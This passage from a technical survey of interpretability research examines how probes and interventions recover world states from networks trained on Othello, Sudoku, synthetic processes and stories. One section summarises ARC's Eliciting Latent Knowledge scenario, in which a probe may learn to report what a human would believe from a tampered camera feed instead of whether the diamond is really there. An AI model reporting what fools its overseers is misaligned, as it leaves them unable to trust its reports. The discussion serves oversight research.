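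The directions that the candidate probes learned are better evidence. Suppose the network stores "5 is in this row", "5 is in this column" and "5 is in this box" along perpendicular directions of equal length. The direction for "5 could go in this cell" is then the negative of the sum of the directions for that cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row have one of these three directions in common, so their cosine similarity should be 1/3. It should be 2/3 for cells that share a row and a box, and zero for unrelated cells. At the sixth layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02.

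This closely matches a prediction that doesn't follow from the cell description. Some of the match could still come from the puzzles, since candidates in the same row are correlated whatever the network does. Training the same probes on artificial activations, as researchers have done for Othello, would show how much.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the activations. They collected 300 grids in which the network was about to place a digit in a certain cell, along with the same grids one step later, when the digit was in place. They then replaced the earlier activations' values with the later ones along three directions, which represent that digit in the cell's row, column and box. When they did this at the fourth layer, the network's score for the placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and its top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

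The 99% is weaker evidence than the fall in the score. At the earliest layer tested, the same edit changed the top prediction in 98.7% of cases, although the directions for rows, columns and boxes take shape only around the fourth layer. Almost any disturbance of the right size may change the top prediction. The fall in the score distinguishes the layers better, since it was only 14 at the earliest one. A stricter test would check whether the edit makes the digit unlikely in every cell of the row, column and box, as the rules require.

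Other parts of the network also follow the units used in the rules. Some attention heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box, three neighbouring rows or three neighbouring columns. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in each head's region and fell slightly elsewhere.

In the last layer, however, the cell is again the natural unit. This layer has 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell, and each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons. Switching off a cell's neurons reduced the probability of the correct placement by 0.59 on average, but hardly affected the score of a second cell that also had only one possible digit. A world-state target with a single level of detail would therefore suit some layers of this network and not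 others.

### One list of moves, two boards

In Othello and Sudoku, the researcher knows which world the data came from. *MetaOthello* removes this certainty by training networks on games with different rules written in the same tokens. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and rule for legal moves as Othello, but when a move traps three or more discs in a line, only the first and last of them flip. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards, with different legal next moves.

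The best prediction for such a list combines the two games:

P(x|s) = P(g₁|s) · [x is legal in g₁]/n₁ + P(g₂|s) · [x is legal in g₂]/n₂.

Here s is the list of moves, g₁ and g₂ are the games, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legal moves now available in them, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The probability of each game depends on how many legal moves were available at each turn, because the program that produced the data picked moves at random.

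Suppose both games were equally common in training and have offered the same number of moves at every turn so far except one, where Othello offered eight and NoMidFlip ten. The move made at that turn had a probability of 1/8 in Othello and 1/10 in NoMidFlip, so the probability that the game is Othello is now 5/9. The probabilities for the next move depend on both games' boards. If Othello allows six next moves and NoMidFlip five, a move that is legal in both has a probability of 5/9 × 1/6 + 4/9 × 1/5, or about 0.18, and a move that is legal in only one has a probability of about 0.09.

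The paper trained eight-layer transformers on 40 million games each, half from one game and half from another. It then compared the directions that linear probes learned for the two boards. Besides NoMidFlip, it used DelFlank, which has a different starting position, lets players move next to any of their own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. It also used Iago, which is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares shuffled. The last column below shows the comparison after one rotation is applied to all the directions at each layer.

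| Othello compared with | Cosine similarity | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions, as a control | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The control in the last row matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even unrelated sets of directions fairly close together. The result for Iago is far above this control. Othello and Iago describe the same game and differ only in their names for the squares, and the network's two codes for the board differ by little more than a rotation. The researchers also fitted a single rotation on activations from all layers together. When they applied it to the activations for an Othello game at any layer except the last, the network predicted the moves of the matching Iago game almost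 perfectly.

NoMidFlip is a harder case because the two boards disagree on some squares. The network mostly uses one set of directions for both games, and edits made with one game's probe worked almost as well on the other game. The directions differ most for the squares where the boards disagree most often. At the last layer, the probability that the boards disagree on a square explained 95% of the variation in how much its directions differed between the games.

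The network distinguishes between the games in its middle layers. In the first four layers, a probe estimated each game's probability no better than a probe on the list of moves alone. From the fifth layer on, the probe on the network's layers was about 90% accurate. Neurons in the fourth layer produce a signal for the squares where the boards differ and almost none for the others, and a single attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on.

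To test this mechanism, the researchers looked at moves that were legal in only one of the two games. The moves legal in Othello had 48% of the total probability on these moves. Pushing the mechanism's components towards Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

With DelFlank, the network keeps only one of the boards. DelFlank allows so many moves that few of its games remain legal in Othello for long. The paper estimates that only about 19,500 of 20 million DelFlank games could still be Othello games after five moves, and about 19 after ten. On move lists that are legal in both games, probes at the fifth layer read the Othello board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Adding a vector for DelFlank at the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy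 to 77%, so the network can still build part of that board if it is steered early enough.

When a list of moves fits both games, the true state of the world can be defined in more than one way. The target could be the board of the game that the program was playing, but you can't tell from the moves which game that was, so even a perfect network will score badly on these lists. The target could instead be both boards, which the moves do determine. But the network that dropped the DelFlank board then also scores badly, although its predictions are hardly worse for it. A third option is to give each board a probability. This fits the best prediction exactly, and part of the definition of the state then comes from the data instead of the rulebook.

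The same question applies to ordinary Othello networks, whose training data never included the rules. Researchers chose the official rules because they knew where the games came from. They could test this choice by training a probe to read the NoMidFlip board from a network trained only on ordinary games. On squares where the two boards differ, this probe should do much worse than a probe for the real board. If it did just as well, the real board's high score would be much weaker evidence for the official rules.

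### When a network's concepts aren't ours

In each of these cases, someone eventually found a description that suited the network. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider the possibility that no familiar description suits a network. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans lead to a video of a safe diamond only because a thief has tampered with the camera. The network must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video, so people would like to read from its activations whether the diamond is really there.

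Christiano and colleagues imagine that the network and the person each reason with a web of linked variables, but that their variables differ. In an easy case, the network has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the person has a variable for where the diamond is, such as in the vault or in a thief's bag. To translate, one can simply search the points for the diamond and report which place it is in. In the worst case, none of the network's variables corresponds to a diamond or a thief, and it is unclear how to translate them at all. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

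The mismatch might be that the network represents atoms where people think of solid objects, or that it predicts social trends without any variable for an individual person. Christiano and colleagues consider the first case useful to think about but unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the network's variables are neither more nor less detailed than ours and may have no short explanation. The Sudoku network's mismatch is mild because, although its middle layers use units that a cell-by-cell description leaves out, those units are easy to explain.

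A probe might not reveal such a mismatch. Suppose researchers train one to report whether the diamond is in the vault, using only cases that people can judge correctly. The probe could learn to translate what the network represents about the diamond, or to report what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. These give the same answer in every training case and differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. This problem doesn't arise in Othello, because the rules determine the correct labels for every board, including boards that would confuse a human player.

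Preferring simple probes may not help either. A probe that imitates a person's judgement has to be about as complex as the person's model of the world, however large the network is, while a probe that translates the network's own variables may have to become more complex as the network grows. With a large enough network, the simplest accurate probe could therefore be the one that imitates the person. These arguments are about what could happen, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case they can imagine. They also allow that language models may mostly use the same concepts as people.

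### What a failed target can show

The best reply to the objection is that a wrong description's failure can be informative if there is a rival description to compare it with. Nanda's account of the Othello result gives an example. The first study had found that a non-linear probe could read the colours and a linear probe couldn't. Either the network stored the board in a non-linear form, or it stored something simpler along directions and the non-linear probe computed the colours from that. Before the answer was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the network stored something simpler along directions, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the first study, expected a non-linear form.

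Nanda then found neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in the fifth layer seemed to respond on odd moves when d1 was white and e2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were the other way round. This makes little sense in terms of black and white, but it is the same pattern each time if the pieces are described as mine and yours. The new description made two predictions that could have failed. A linear probe should read the board, and a simple change along the probe's directions should change the predicted moves. Both predictions were correct. The researchers had started with the wrong coding and corrected it using evidence from the network's activations.

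Such comparisons depend on limiting how a description may be connected to the activations, as Sutter and colleagues proved for alignment maps. They also repeated an earlier experiment on a network that has to determine whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. With simple maps, the first layer had matched the proposed algorithms better than later layers did, but with more flexible maps this difference disappeared. A test between mine-or-yours and black-or-white therefore works because the probes are linear, and its result is only as reliable as the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

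Several descriptions can also pass the same strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions, then searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With different labels, the same function gives a disc's colour from its owner and the player to move.

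The researchers first proposed two algorithms for the function and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, some for each algorithm. They then worked in the other direction and looked for parts of the network that could compute the function by themselves. They found 85, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

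The problem got worse in larger networks, where the median number of matches for proposed algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some reason to expect fewer rival explanations in a network that has to predict many different moves, but nobody can count them all in a network the size of Othello-GPT.

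Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control what a network does. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and predict the same motion. For a world-state target, whether rival descriptions matter depends on the claim. A researcher needs just one description that passes the tests to show that Othello-GPT carries the colour of e5 in a usable form. But showing that the network represents the board as "mine" and "yours" and in no other way would require ruling out every rival description, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

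## Can the data settle the description without the analyst?

Some researchers have tried to derive the state of the world from the data, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose its variables or test rival descriptions one at a time.

### States defined by the future

One way is to make the whole future of a sequence the relevance variable and to group histories by what they predict. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if

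P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for futures of every length. The original papers call these groups causal states, although the definition involves only prediction and no interventions. For the walker on five positions, the predictive states are the five positions.

*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects this idea to the information bottleneck. The predictive states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future, so one finds them by first keeping everything that helps with prediction and then discarding as much of the rest as possible. Discarding first would put all histories in a single state, which is sufficient only for a process like repeated coin tossing.

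The bottleneck gives up as much as 1/β bits of prediction to make the summary one bit smaller. As β grows without limit, it gives up no prediction, and Shalizi and Crutchfield conclude that its groups are then the predictive states. Their result is for the simple case in which each output depends only on the current input. They also point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the same grouping in the 1970s as part of a theory of scientific explanation.

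*Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2018) extends the result to sequences, with the past as X and the future as Y. The formula for the best encoding stays the same. As β grows without limit, the encoding assigns each history to the state that matches its predictions exactly. But if there is no penalty on the size of the summary, a complete list of past tokens scores as well as the predictive states do. Some pressure to compress, however slight, is therefore needed to favor the predictive states.

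When the relevance variable is the future, the analyst no longer decides what the state includes or how finely to divide it. In chess games between people, for example, two histories can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength. The likely next moves then differ, so the histories belong to different predictive states, even if the analyst never thought to include skill.

The analyst still has to choose the names. A predictive state is a group of histories and has no internal parts, so a list of the predictive states of Othello would not include squares or discs. The list also gives no reason to prefer "mine and yours" over "black and white", because both codings divide the histories into the same groups once the player to move is known.

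### A hidden state that leaves no trace in the future

A description based only on predicting the future can also leave out part of the true state, as it did with the lamps that never affected the walker's tokens. Suppose a machine has two internal states, A and B. At every step it tosses a fair coin, whichever state it is in, and then moves to A or B with equal probability. Its hidden state has an entropy of 1 bit, but every history of tosses predicts the same future tosses, so there is only one predictive state, with an entropy of zero.

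Now suppose the machine moves to A after heads and to B after tails. The last toss determines the hidden state, but the next toss is fair in both states, so there is still only one predictive state. The hidden state matters for prediction only if it affects the tosses, for example if the probability of heads is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B.

| Machine | Entropy of hidden state | Information in the past about it | Entropy of predictive state |
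|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, fair tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Moves according to the last toss, fair tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Moves according to the last toss, biased tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If someone cares about the hidden state in the middle row, perhaps because the machine wears out faster in state B, they have to add it to the relevance variable themselves.

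### Belief states and a fractal

The tokens so far often give only partial evidence about the hidden state. The best predictor then tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given those tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do this.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. The table gives the observer's beliefs after different tokens.

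| Tokens seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, but they differ about the one after it. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities, the belief after seeing token x is

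η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process emits x and moves from one given hidden state to another. The column of ones, **1**, adds up the results so that the new probabilities can be scaled to sum to one.

A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about its hidden state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point fell near the centre of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from just any activations. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs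 also worked on the other 80%.

For Mess3, the next-token probabilities explain the distances between activations about as well as the beliefs do, so this result doesn't show that the network keeps more than it needs to predict the next token. The evidence for that comes from a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The true distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances found in the network, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%.

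No single layer represented these beliefs well, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find them. By the last layer, the network had lost distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction. A probe on the last layer alone would have missed most of this result, as with the chess networks.

The evidence also comes only from reading the beliefs out of the network. Shai and colleagues didn't edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed, and they say they haven't shown that the network updates its beliefs the way the formula describes. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the process of random bits perfectly without a linear code for the beliefs, so the linear code is something that training happened to produce.

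### How much depends on the chosen generator?

The researchers wrote the programs that generated these sequences, and the beliefs are about the hidden states of those programs. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many programs of this kind can generate the same sequences. An analyst who assumed a different program would calculate different beliefs.

The choice between two programs that generate the same sequences matters less than it seems to if neither uses more dimensions than it needs, because a linear regression will fit the beliefs of both equally well. The probability of any future sequence w is ηT⁽ʷ⁾**1**, where η is the belief and T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the matrices for the tokens in w, so it is a linear function of η. Without unneeded dimensions, different beliefs always predict different futures. Both programs must assign the same probabilities to future sequences after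 any history, so one program's beliefs are a linear function of the other's.

So the experiment didn't depend on choosing the right program, but it also can't show that the network represents the three hidden states the researchers wrote down. The data determine the pattern of beliefs only up to a linear map, which leaves open where the corners of the triangle go, the points that count as definite states of the world.

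If a program has unnecessary states, beliefs about them can contain information that doesn't help predict the future. For example, the machine that tosses a fair coin moves to state A or B according to the last toss. Its observer is always certain which state it is in, but this has no bearing on later tosses. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs about the states of the smallest program.

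They suggest that this theory explains the board representations found in Othello networks, since the board determines the probabilities of all later moves. But the theory gives no reason to represent the whole board late in the game, when the colours of some discs no longer affect any legal move.

### Five processes in one stream of tokens

A belief state is a single point, while an analyst usually describes the world as separate parts, such as squares or objects. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks find such parts by themselves.

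They ran five small processes in parallel, three copies of Mess3 and two of another process with four possible outputs. A single token recorded all five outputs at once, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. The network received each token only as an integer, with no indication of which combination of outputs it stood for.

A network could represent its beliefs about the five processes in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of their states. Each process has three possible states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, which vary in 242 dimensions because they must sum to one. A factored representation tracks each process separately and needs two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. If the processes are independent, the factored representation loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives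 the joint ones.

Explaining 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By this measure, the factored representation should need 10 and the joint one 135. The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. The main network had only 120 numbers in its residual stream, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 had enough room for it and still gave similar results.

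The researchers then made factoring costly by replacing some tokens with random ones. An invented example with two switches shows why this matters. Each switch is on or off with equal probability. A message reports both settings correctly half the time and is random otherwise. After the message "on, on", there is a probability of 1/2 that the message is correct, so the probability that both switches are on is

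1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

Each switch has a 3/4 probability of being on. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 9/16 for both being on, which is too low. The beliefs about the switches are now correlated, because the message was either right about both or uninformative about both. A factored representation can't record this correlation.

At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With 20% of tokens replaced, they stayed near the factored solution throughout training. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are biased towards factoring, even when this makes their predictions less accurate.

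The bias may come partly from how these networks produce their outputs. A transformer calculates a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. When probabilities multiply, scores add, so the output step can combine five separate representations by addition. The bias may also arise because networks tend to learn the strongest patterns first, and the correlations between processes are weaker than the patterns within each one. Either explanation would make factoring likely in language models too, which use the same kind of output.

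The experiment only partly removes the analyst's choice. Anyone could have found the count of 11 dimensions without knowing about the processes. But to find which dimensions belonged to which process, the researchers had to vary one process's outputs while holding the other four fixed, which they could do only because they had built the generator. Each belief in these processes also corresponds to exactly one next-output prediction, so the results can't show whether networks also factor information that matters only for predicting later tokens.

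### Why pictures alone don't reveal their factors

Even if networks tend to represent the world in parts, we can't recover those parts from unlabelled data without further assumptions, as Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019. Their theorem covers any two or more independent, continuous factors. Infinitely many transformations turn such factors into new variables that have the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on all the original factors. The data alone therefore can't determine which set of variables produced it.

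Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent factors, a and b, that both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

If a and b follow the same bell curve, u and v are also independent and follow that curve. A second program could pick u and v at random from it, calculate a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and then draw the picture as before. It would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. If the factors have other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, mix the two in the same way, and then reverse the stretching.

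A method can still recover the factors from unlabelled pictures, but only if something other than the pictures' distribution favours them, such as the design of the network. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) calls a setting identifiable if only one model in the class under consideration could have generated the data, apart from certain symmetries. Analysts make a setting identifiable by assuming more about the world.

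One option is to assume that the data are linear mixtures of independent factors that don't follow bell curves. Take two factors that are each +1 or −1. Their sum is zero exactly when their difference isn't, so the sum and the difference are dependent, and a method that looks for independent variables will reject them. Such a method can recover the original factors, though not their order or scale. This works because the mixing is linear. If the mixing can be any smooth function, the stretching trick applies again to continuous factors.

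Changes over time can also help settle the description. In the bell-curve example, suppose successive values of a have a correlation of 0.9 and successive values of b a correlation of 0.1. The present value of u then has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the next value of v, while a and b remain unrelated at every delay. If a and b changed at the same rate, this difference between the two descriptions would disappear. The five-process experiment used sequences, so its result doesn't conflict with the theorem about single pictures.

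A third way is to collect pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor. If a changes and b doesn't, both u and v change, so the pairs favour a and b over u and v. But whoever makes the pairs decides what counts as one change. If they always move an object along one of the two diagonals, the pairs will favour diagonal distances over rows and columns. The analyst's description then shapes how the data is collected instead of how it is labelled.

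### Values that the training data leave open

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, ask the more modest question of which parts of an analyst's proposed description the training data confirm. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each text gave the grid before and after the program ran, then the program itself, which was a list of 6 to 10 actions such as "move", "turn left" and "put marker". The texts never showed the grid at any step in between.

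Different rules can explain the same text. In one of Jin and Rinard's examples, "put marker" makes the robot jump to a random place, and the "turn right" that follows moves it back, places the marker and turns the robot right. The final grid is the same as under the ordinary rules, but the intermediate grid is different. Jin and Rinard call a hidden value bound if every set of rules that could have produced the training data gives the same result for it, and free if some of those sets give different results.

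In the experiment, the grids after 6 to 10 actions are bound, because the training texts show the final grids of programs of those lengths. The grids after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions are free. A probe trained on bound values and tested on free ones shows whether the network's representation extends to cases that the training data don't determine.

Whether a value is free also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Jin and Rinard allow each step of a program to follow different rules. If they made the ordinary assumption that "move" means the same thing at every step, all the values would become bound, including those that the data alone leave free. Texts with six and seven actions together show what a single action does to any grid, because six turns that cancel out leave the starting grid unchanged. The same rule would then determine the result of every action in a program.

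Jin and Rinard also use alternative rules as a control for the probe. They label the same programs a second time with the meanings of three actions exchanged, so that "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move and "move" means turn right. The two sets of rules are equally complicated, so a probe that computed the grids itself from the list of actions should do equally well under both. If the probe does better under the true rules, the network must have contributed something specific to them. The table gives approximate results at the end of training for probes for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

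| Probe and values | Accuracy | Lead over the exchanged rules |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, bound values | 48% | 12 points |
| One hidden layer, free values | 52% | 4 points |
| Two hidden layers, bound values | 51% | 15 points |
| Two hidden layers, free values | 58% | 7 points |

The comparison with the exchanged rules suggests that the network represents the free values worse, although accuracy alone suggests the opposite. The free values include grids only a few actions from the start, which a probe can probably work out with little help.

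The control's result depends heavily on which alternative the analyst picks. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only "move" and "turn left", the lead was nearly the same as before. When they exchanged only left and right, it fell to around zero, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the true one and the labels were very similar. They treat one clear lead as enough to show that the network has learned the hidden state, and don't count a failure against that conclusion. This is reasonable for showing that the network learned something about the true rules, but it can easily miss other rules that fit equally well.

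Reading the NoMidFlip board from a network trained on ordinary Othello would be a control of the same kind. It would be fair only if the NoMidFlip board is at least as easy to read from a network trained on NoMidFlip as the ordinary board is from a network trained on Othello.

### Variables that two observers must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same data with their own hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses. If she can, her description is more than a personal choice, because anyone who explains the data must already have the information in her variable.

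They assume that the two observers divide the data into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probabilities of everything in them. Each observer's hidden variable must also satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can work it out from either part alone.

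The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but Alice's variable, Λ, is a function of each. Something that depends only on X₁ and also only on X₂ can't vary if the two are independent, so Λ is constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Λ. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each.

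Suppose a program draws pairs of pictures that always show the same shape, with the size and position chosen independently for each picture. Either picture reveals the shape, and the pictures are independent once the shape is known, so the shape is a natural latent. Any other variable that explains the connection between the pictures must contain the shape. If the pictures also share their size, the natural latent is shape and size together. The theory doesn't separate these into two factors, so the problem that Locatello and colleagues identified still applies to the combination.

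An Othello board isn't a natural latent between past and future moves. It satisfies mediation for random games, since past moves add no information about future ones once the board and the player to move are known. It fails redundancy because the remaining moves don't reveal the colour of every disc. Bob could therefore use the future moves as his hidden variable, and the board wouldn't be a function of them. The predictive state is still the smallest complete summary among functions of the past, but this is a weaker guarantee than a natural latent provides.

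### How well does the guarantee hold up?

In practice, the two conditions hold only approximately, but the theorem still applies. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias exactly explains any dependence between the batches. Either batch is usually enough to tell which side is more common, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

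Exact natural latents are fragile. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls them "measure-zero objects" and notes that 1% noise can destroy them. Suppose X₁ is a random bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. Only a constant can be determined exactly from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. If X₁ is used as an approximate natural latent, X₂ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, which may be good enough.

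The same example shows why it is hard to define what two variables share. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes two older definitions that give different values here, neither equal to the mutual information of 0.92 bits. The first is the size of the largest variable that each part determines exactly, which is zero bits. The second is the least information a variable must carry to explain the dependence, which is about 0.99 bits.

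A more serious problem arises when the observers' predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, describes a line that transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty.

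One reader replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, so they should have different concepts. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A network and a person rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a small measured difference between their predictions doesn't ensure that their hidden variables match. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, its authors acknowledge this weakness and say that another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, avoids it.

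Part of the theory also took a long time to prove. A variable can satisfy weaker versions of the conditions while containing random noise of its own. Such variables are easier to test for, but the guarantee of translation is much less clean for them. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a noisy natural latent exists, a noiseless one that is nearly as good also exists. Their first proof relied on a result that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed to be false, according to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025). A new proof followed in August 2026.

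Even if the predictions match exactly, the analyst must still choose how to split the data into two parts, and this choice determines which variables are natural. In Sudoku, for example, dividing the grid by rows could give different natural latents from dividing it by boxes. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find which of the network's variables corresponds to which word.

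Finally, people often care about facts that their instruments don't reveal. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond in the vault, and a thief feeds both the same false picture. That picture is a natural latent between the two feeds, since either one reveals it and it explains why they agree. The diamond's presence is not a natural latent, because neither feed shows whether it is still there.

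## What can be done in language models, where the true state is seldom known?

Most text comes without a record of the situation it describes. A novel doesn't come with a table of where every person and object is after each sentence, and nobody can work one out from rules, as they can for a game of Othello. Researchers therefore start from a known state, produce a text about it, and look for that state in the activations of a model that reads the text. Jin and Rinard did this with their robot programs, and others have done it with stories in ordinary English.

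### Stories written from a known state

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) began this work with the language models BART and T5. Its Alchemy texts say what several beakers contain and then give instructions, such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. The text doesn't mention the contents again, but a program works them out after each instruction. Other texts come from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. Linear probes on T5 recovered the whole state exactly in 14.3% of cases in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have been right in 0% and 9.7% of cases, respectively.

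The results for single objects are weaker. The probe was right about 75.5% of beakers, but guessing that every beaker still had its original contents would have been right for 62.7%. On Garg's scale, where 0 is what simple information gives and 1 is perfect, the probe scores only (75.5 − 62.7)/(100 − 62.7), or 0.34. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports a similar criticism by Kim and Schuster (2023), who found that most of the original accuracy came from trivial cases.

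Li, Nye and Andreas got better evidence by intervening on T5's activations. They took the activations for a text in which the first beaker is emptied, and replaced the part for the second beaker with activations from a text in which the second is emptied instead. After the swap, 75.4% of the instructions T5 produced were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

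Drożdż and Heilbron made the stories more natural and compared models with people. Their program fills templates with characters who carry objects between places, so each object's final location is known. People answered 75.3% of open questions about an object's final location correctly, and did worse when they had to track more objects and movements. When people and models only had to choose between locations, a model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and two models with about 70 billion were almost always right. These results show that the models can determine where an object is, but not whether they track its location while processing the story.

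### Credit for leaving things as they were

As with the beakers, most of a state stays the same from one step to the next, so a method can score well without getting any of the changes right. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) measures this effect using programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. Running a program gives its exact state after any action, including variables that don't appear on the screen.

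In one example, a player moves a basket to catch falling apples. The state has 496 fields. The basket is at position 208, and pressing the right arrow would move it 40 steps, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. It catches an apple there, and the score rises from 7 to 8. Six fields change, so a prediction that nothing changes is correct for 490 of the 496 fields, or 98.8%.

Lin and Zhang's main score gives credit for a changed field only if the prediction both names the field and gives its correct new value. Suppose someone knows that the arrow adds 40 but forgets about the edge, and predicts only that the basket moves to 248. They have named one of the six changed fields and no wrong ones, so if names alone counted, their precision would be 1 and their recall 1/6, for an F1 score of 2/7, or about 29%. Their main score is zero because 248 is the wrong value.

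Across the benchmark's simpler programs, predicting no change received 91.4% of full-state credit after sequences of actions, but none on single actions that changed something. These figures come from different test items, but they show that a model can get a high full-state score without predicting any changes. Seven leading models scored at most 30.0% on the changed fields without seeing the program and at most 55.4% when they could read it, though these scores are based on only 17 items.

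Lin and Zhang test models' predictions rather than their activations, but probes need the same check. In the Othello opening f5 f6, White's reply changes two squares, so a probe that recovered only the previous board would still be right about 62 of the 64. A researcher should therefore report a probe's accuracy separately for squares, boxes or beakers that have just changed.

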